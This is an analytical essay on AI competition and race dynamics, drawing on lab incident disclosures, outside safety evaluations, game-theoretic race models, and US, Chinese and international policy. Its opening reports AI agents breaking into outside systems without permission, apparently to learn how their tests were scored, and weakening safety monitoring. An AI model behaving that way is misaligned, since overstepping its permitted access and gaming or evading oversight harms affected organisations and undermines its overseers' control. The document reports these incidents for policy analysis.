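OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). METR investigated the best known case, the break-in at Hugging Face, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

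Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the tests to the real internet.

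Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of such tests. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, while collecting records to share with METR. It then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's account doesn't show that competition caused any of this. A company with more time might have checked its partner's set-up or kept its agents in a more secure environment, but nothing in the account suggests that anybody considered a safeguard and rejected it to save time. People also misconfigure computers when they have no competitors. Even the incomplete first search had a different cause. Anthropic says it chose a quick method because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon.

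The cluster of OpenAI cases in May and June is weak evidence that competition makes developers cut corners. The company may have been rushing, its models may have become more capable, or it may have started looking harder for such cases. Better evidence would be internal records of safety measures that staff proposed and managers rejected, or a comparison of accident rates in hurried and unhurried periods.

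The companies' response to these incidents is easier to interpret. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning afterward to improve safety. This fits the earlier extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which ordinary accidents cost the developer money.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the temporary slowdowns a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Both companies slowed down after similar embarrassments, so the episode is weak evidence about whether either would slow down alone.

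### What outside evaluators found

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. On misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, it argued that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that known problems would do little harm, and that severe unknown problems were very unlikely. A commentary on cybersecurity, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

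METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

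METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) covers the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

These findings suggest that the safety margin depends on models staying weak, but every new generation is stronger. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms risk disaster whenever capability gets ahead of safety research.

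The reviews don't show why safety research is behind. Cotra blames the state of the science, since nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught a model to pass them. If so, even a company with no rivals and plenty of money would struggle to write a convincing report. But it could wait until it had one, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on is less likely to wait. So competition may explain why companies keep building without a better argument, even if ignorance can explain why the current one is weak.

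Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a proper watchdog. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit the company.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. A captured evaluator would also be unlikely to call its client's report far from adequate. They describe the review as fairly lightweight, because they had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic has since given METR much wider access. Independence matters most when an evaluator finds something that would delay the company by months, and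 there is no public example of that yet.

### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. The signers include computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark, and range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. More than a thousand people signed within a week.

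The models predict that a company in either kind of dilemma will warn of a danger while racing towards it, so doing both isn't necessarily hypocritical. Critics have a better point when they say that Anthropic helps create the pressure it complains about. If Anthropic speeds up because OpenAI might win, it gives OpenAI the same reason to speed up.

Amodei admits as much in his November essay, where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His defence is what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is workable and competition then pushes other companies to adopt it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue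 or part of its lead for its mission.

If this is right, competition for staff and customers rewards a company for being careful, so rivalry can improve safety as well as damage it. The evidence is an interested party's recollection, though outsiders could check it by looking at how soon other companies copy particular practices. Competition should also do more to encourage practices that applicants can see than costly precautions inside the company.

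Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic's example recruits others to the race towards safer practices, but thinks this is a bad trade-off because it also recruits them to the race towards superintelligence, and even the best current practices are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can also set a good example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the argument that Anthropic has to be at the front.

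### A delay that nobody forced

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were better protection against theft of the model and better alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

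He also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. He said the company has also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This delay could cost it sales.

Neither condition in Anthropic's February policy clearly applied. The company had no obvious lead, and its rivals had not shown that their models were safe. So Anthropic did more than it had promised. This suggests that a company may drop a binding commitment to keep the choice open, and still sometimes choose to wait.

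It may not have given up much by delaying the pretraining run. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied some of the numbers in Gan's model, used its own forecasting model to estimate the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues while the pretraining run waits.

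The waiting period would have more effect if Anthropic continued it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of estimates below are not independent. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
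|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The effect is limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even the longer wait is well short of that. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he thought he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

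### Does anyone slow down alone?

Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down without an agreement, which is consistent with Gao's statement that nobody would stop. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, an actual six-week setback would use up half of it, but a setback of two or three days would use up about 3%.

It is also unclear whether the delay hurt Anthropic. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. The shares had been volatile, and one morning's price is weak evidence, but investors did not react as if the company were throwing away its lead. A reputation for care may also help Anthropic with recruits, customers and lawmakers. Outsiders can't check whether it would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

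The delay is hardest to reconcile with Tan's model, in which a player who would rather lead than follow never waits. It fits better with Armstrong and colleagues' model and Gan's, in which competing developers usually take some precautions but too few. Under those two models, we would therefore expect a small voluntary delay even in a dangerous race.

Rivals' next moves will be more informative. In a trust dilemma, a company that sees Anthropic hold back has a reason to do the same, while in a prisoner's dilemma it should use the six weeks to get ahead. So far the others have mostly just made statements. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that after Amodei's first essay in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all publicly agreed within a day that the industry should pace itself. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of them, had dissented two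 days before. By early December it was too soon to say whether anyone would match the training delay.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He and Lifland also disagree about how long safety research needs. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland expects this to take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

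## How governments have behaved

Amodei and Lifland's disagreement about a pause depends partly on what China would do if the United States slowed down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models that choice. In the model, two countries each choose either normal development or accelerated development, which gives less attention to reducing risk.

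The first country to build AGI receives A. The other, which can adopt the technology later, receives B, so the prize W is A − B. Countries that choose the same speed have equal chances of winning, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance by g. If either accelerates, both pay a cost D for the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. (Abraham and colleagues write D as c and g as 0.5 − x.)

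Suppose A is 150, B is 50 and g is 20 percentage points. The table uses these invented numbers to compare a small danger with a larger one.

| | Payoffs if D is 10 | Payoffs if D is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither accelerates** | 100 each | 100 each |
| **One accelerates** | 110 for it, 70 for the other | 90 for it, 50 for the other |
| **Both accelerate** | 90 each | 70 each |

When gW is greater than the danger, D, accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does. Here gW is 20, so a danger of 10 produces a prisoner's dilemma. A danger of 30 produces a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

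However large D is, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because it will pay D either way. That follows from a strong assumption, which is that both countries pay D even if the careful one wins. If only the winner's carelessness mattered, a country in this example would hold back against an accelerating rival once D exceeded about 67. (This variation is a simple calculation and isn't in the paper.)

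### When AGI could take years

In a second version of the model, the countries develop AI year after year, and AGI may arrive in any year. Until it does, they earn returns from ordinary AI. How soon they expect AGI determines how much these returns matter.

If D is 10, accelerating alone brings a one-off gain of 10 when AGI arrives. Suppose it also lowers a country's interim returns by 2 a year, perhaps because hasty products are unreliable. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the country can expect four years of interim returns first. It would lose 8 by accelerating, which is less than 10, so it accelerates. If the chance is 10%, it can expect nine years of returns and would lose 18, so it holds back if its rival does.

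A belief that AGI is close encourages racing only if racing reduces earnings in the meantime. If faster development earns more each year, a longer wait makes racing more attractive. AI companies seem closer to this second case, since their customers want the newest models.

Restraint can still hold in that case if countries react to each other. Suppose two careful countries each earn 5 a year, a country that accelerates alone earns 7, and two that both accelerate earn 4 each. With a 10% yearly chance of AGI, accelerating for good against a rival that never reacts is worth 173, compared with 145 for holding back. If the rival would respond the next year by accelerating for good, accelerating is worth only 131. Each country then has a reason to hold back, as long as the other would notice if it accelerated. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each country to verify what the other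 is doing.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, exactly one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI, and both hold the same beliefs about its benefits and risks. Abraham and colleagues list these assumptions among those future work could relax.

As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, adding a probability q that AGI is possible doesn't change the best choice in the one-shot version. In the repeated version, interim returns matter more as doubt grows, because they are all either country will get if AGI is impossible. A government with strong doubts should therefore choose whichever speed is better for ordinary business.

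Differences in belief matter more, because one confident government is enough to start a race. Suppose the United States thinks D is 10, China thinks it is 30, and each knows the other's view. The United States accelerates whatever China does. China would prefer that neither accelerate, but since the United States will, China expects 70 from accelerating and 50 from holding back, so it accelerates too.

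But accelerating costs nothing up front in the model. If accelerating cost 2, China would gain 20q − 2 by joining, and would stay out if it put q below 10%. As in the earlier game between a believer and a sceptic, disagreement about feasibility reduces racing only when racing costs money.

### Sabotage and other strategies

Countries can also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper from June (Root 2026), models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the one-shot game each side does better by sabotaging the other. Competition gets worse when the model adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

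Repeating the game also makes things worse in Root's model, whereas in the model of Abraham and colleagues repetition can support restraint. So the length of the contest between the two countries isn't in itself a reason for optimism. The two papers agree more closely about danger. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

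Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this threat isn't credible, because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. If so, sabotage might still delay a rival, but the threat of it wouldn't deter a state from seeking dominance.

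Policy advice varies just as widely. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In RAND's 2025 model, mutual restraint is rational only if the danger outweighs the advantage of accelerating and each state trusts the other. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

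In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and learn to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. They recommend neither winning the race nor slowing it. This strategy suits a government that is unsure about the prize, much as cheap countermeasures suited Soviet leaders who doubted the American missile shield.

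### American plans and chip controls

The Trump administration clearly sees a contest, since it titled its main AI strategy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan treats winning as both a security and an economic necessity. Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power", which sounds like a decisive lead, but in the same sentence he looked forward to new industries.

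The measures are mostly industrial policy. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes three orders that Trump issued with the plan. One speeds up the building of data centres, one promotes exports of complete American AI systems, and one requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral. In a hearing paper, the House Science Committee (2026) noted that the plan has much in common with an earlier congressional report, including more computing power for researchers and AI education in schools. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a few years would have little reason to prioritise AI education in schools.

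The plan's security measures fit a race better. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening. The export controls have since become stricter. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips destined for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

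In a race model, chip controls raise a rival's costs. In the earlier game where losing cost 400, it was worth racing against a racing rival if q was above 4%. If controls tripled the rival's cost of racing from 10 to 30, the threshold would rise to 12%. That would deter a government that put q between 4% and 12%, but not one that thought the prize likely.

The controls might also change what the rival believes. The United States gives up sales to impose them, so a sceptical government could take them as a sign that the Americans have good reason to expect a prize. If it thought strict controls were three times as likely when the prize exists as when it doesn't, it would raise its estimate of the chance of a prize from 5% to about 14%, just enough to justify joining the race despite the higher cost. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that Beijing reasons this way.

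Chip controls don't prove that Washington believes in a decisive lead, because a government could want to keep advanced chips from a military rival even if it expected AI to improve only gradually. The Commerce Department announced its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Washington has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A government that thought those chips might decide the balance of power seems unlikely to allow their sale for a share of the revenue.

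### The White House Accord

American safety policy has mostly let companies decide how fast to develop AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up government reviews of powerful models before their release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for each review. PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. The final order allowed 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called it an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

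Even a 90-day review would have slowed the race less than it might seem, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research during the review. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November would restrict that use.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but hasn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CBS News describes the framework as voluntary, while Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. The public doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether companies can also share those models with other governments for testing.

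The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Nvidia and five AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed it. According to Gan, each company promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
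- an independent board committee to oversee the results

The accord has no penalties, no limit on speed and no requirement to publish the audits. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But as Gan points out, each company could still choose its own pace if the four layers became law.

The signers disagree about the pact's significance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

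This combination fits a government that wants to win and also worries about accidents, but it fits equally well with one that wants a profitable industry the public will trust. A limit on speed would have been more informative, because it would have reduced the companies' lead.

The accord and the chip rule could have worked together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who is further ahead can be more careful, so slowing China down could give American companies time for safety work. But the accord doesn't require them to use the time that way.

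### Is Beijing racing for a breakthrough?

Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on putting AI to wide use. China's published plans support this. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan that calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Xi Jinping had told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

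Chinese companies also give away many of their best models. Open-weight releases help spread AI through an economy and attract foreign users, but a developer that expected its next model to give it a decisive lead would be foolish to let rivals download it.

The other reading is supported by statements from the heads of Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. China's official ambitions are also larger than the AI Plus targets. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi's speech to the Politburo also called for self-reliance in advanced chips.

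Such statements by executives are weak evidence of the state's priorities. Wu was speaking at a conference for Alibaba's cloud business, and talk of superintelligence helps to sell computing power. Published government plans are better evidence, although they would be unlikely to mention a secret project.

China's limited computing power makes its behaviour harder to interpret. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites and doesn't measure the total gap between the countries.

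A country this short of chips might concentrate on applications because it doubts that a decisive prize exists, or because the shortage keeps it from competing for one. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. That supports the second explanation, at least for his company.

China's use of its scarce chips is more revealing. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough could pool them for one national project, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others each train their own models. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Using Huawei chips to serve customers fits China's emphasis on wide use, though it may also free Nvidia chips for training.

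On the public evidence, the Chinese state looks more like a fast follower than a country racing to be first. It may expect to copy whatever American companies discover, which in RAND's model would make B almost as large as A and the prize small. It would then have little reason to start a race, but it might still join one if it came to think that the Americans could keep a breakthrough to themselves. Strict chip controls could encourage that fear.

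### Proposals for restraint

Other governments have tried to get the leaders to agree on limits. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

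Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

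None of the three proposals limits speed so far. The Manchester Compact has one advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China both belong to the G20. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain is asking others to agree before it binds its own companies.

Such declarations would help more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, and shared reports of incidents might persuade the two leading powers that the danger is large enough to put them in a trust dilemma. The two powers would still need a way to check that nobody was cheating. The outside testing in September's accord and November's Paris Call concerns whether models are safe, while a pact on pace would require inspectors to know how much computing power each country was using for research.

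The countries proposing restraint also have less to lose from it. If the leading countries slowed down, British, French and Canadian developers would have more time to catch up. Support from these three governments is therefore weak evidence that a government in the lead would accept a limit.

### Race or industrial rivalry?

The table compares how well each government's behavior fits a race for an uncertain but decisive prize with how well it fits ordinary competition for markets.

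| Conduct | Race for a decisive prize | Ordinary industrial rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| The United States speeds up data-centre building | Fits | Fits |
| The United States promotes exports of complete AI systems | Fits poorly, because it sends scarce chips abroad | Fits well |
| The United States restricts Chinese access to chips | Fits well | Fits poorly, because it costs American companies sales |
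| The United States sells some advanced chips to China for a share of the revenue | Fits poorly | Fits well |
| American companies accept audits but no limit on speed | Fits | Fits |
| China sets targets for the use of AI | Fits poorly, unless chips are the constraint | Fits well |
| China seeks self-reliance in chips | Fits | Fits |

The chip restrictions aren't conclusive evidence of a race for a decisive lead, because ordinary military caution would also explain them. The other measures mostly fit both such a race and industrial rivalry, or fit industrial rivalry better. Governments may also be pursuing both aims, with security officials worrying about a decisive lead while trade officials try to sell chips.

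A government that was confident of a decisive prize would probably control AI development more tightly than the United States does now. During the Manhattan Project, the United States put the work under a single military command and kept it secret. In 2026 it lets several companies compete, sell their models abroad and raise money from the public. This makes more sense if the government thinks a decisive prize is only a possibility, or hasn't settled on a view.
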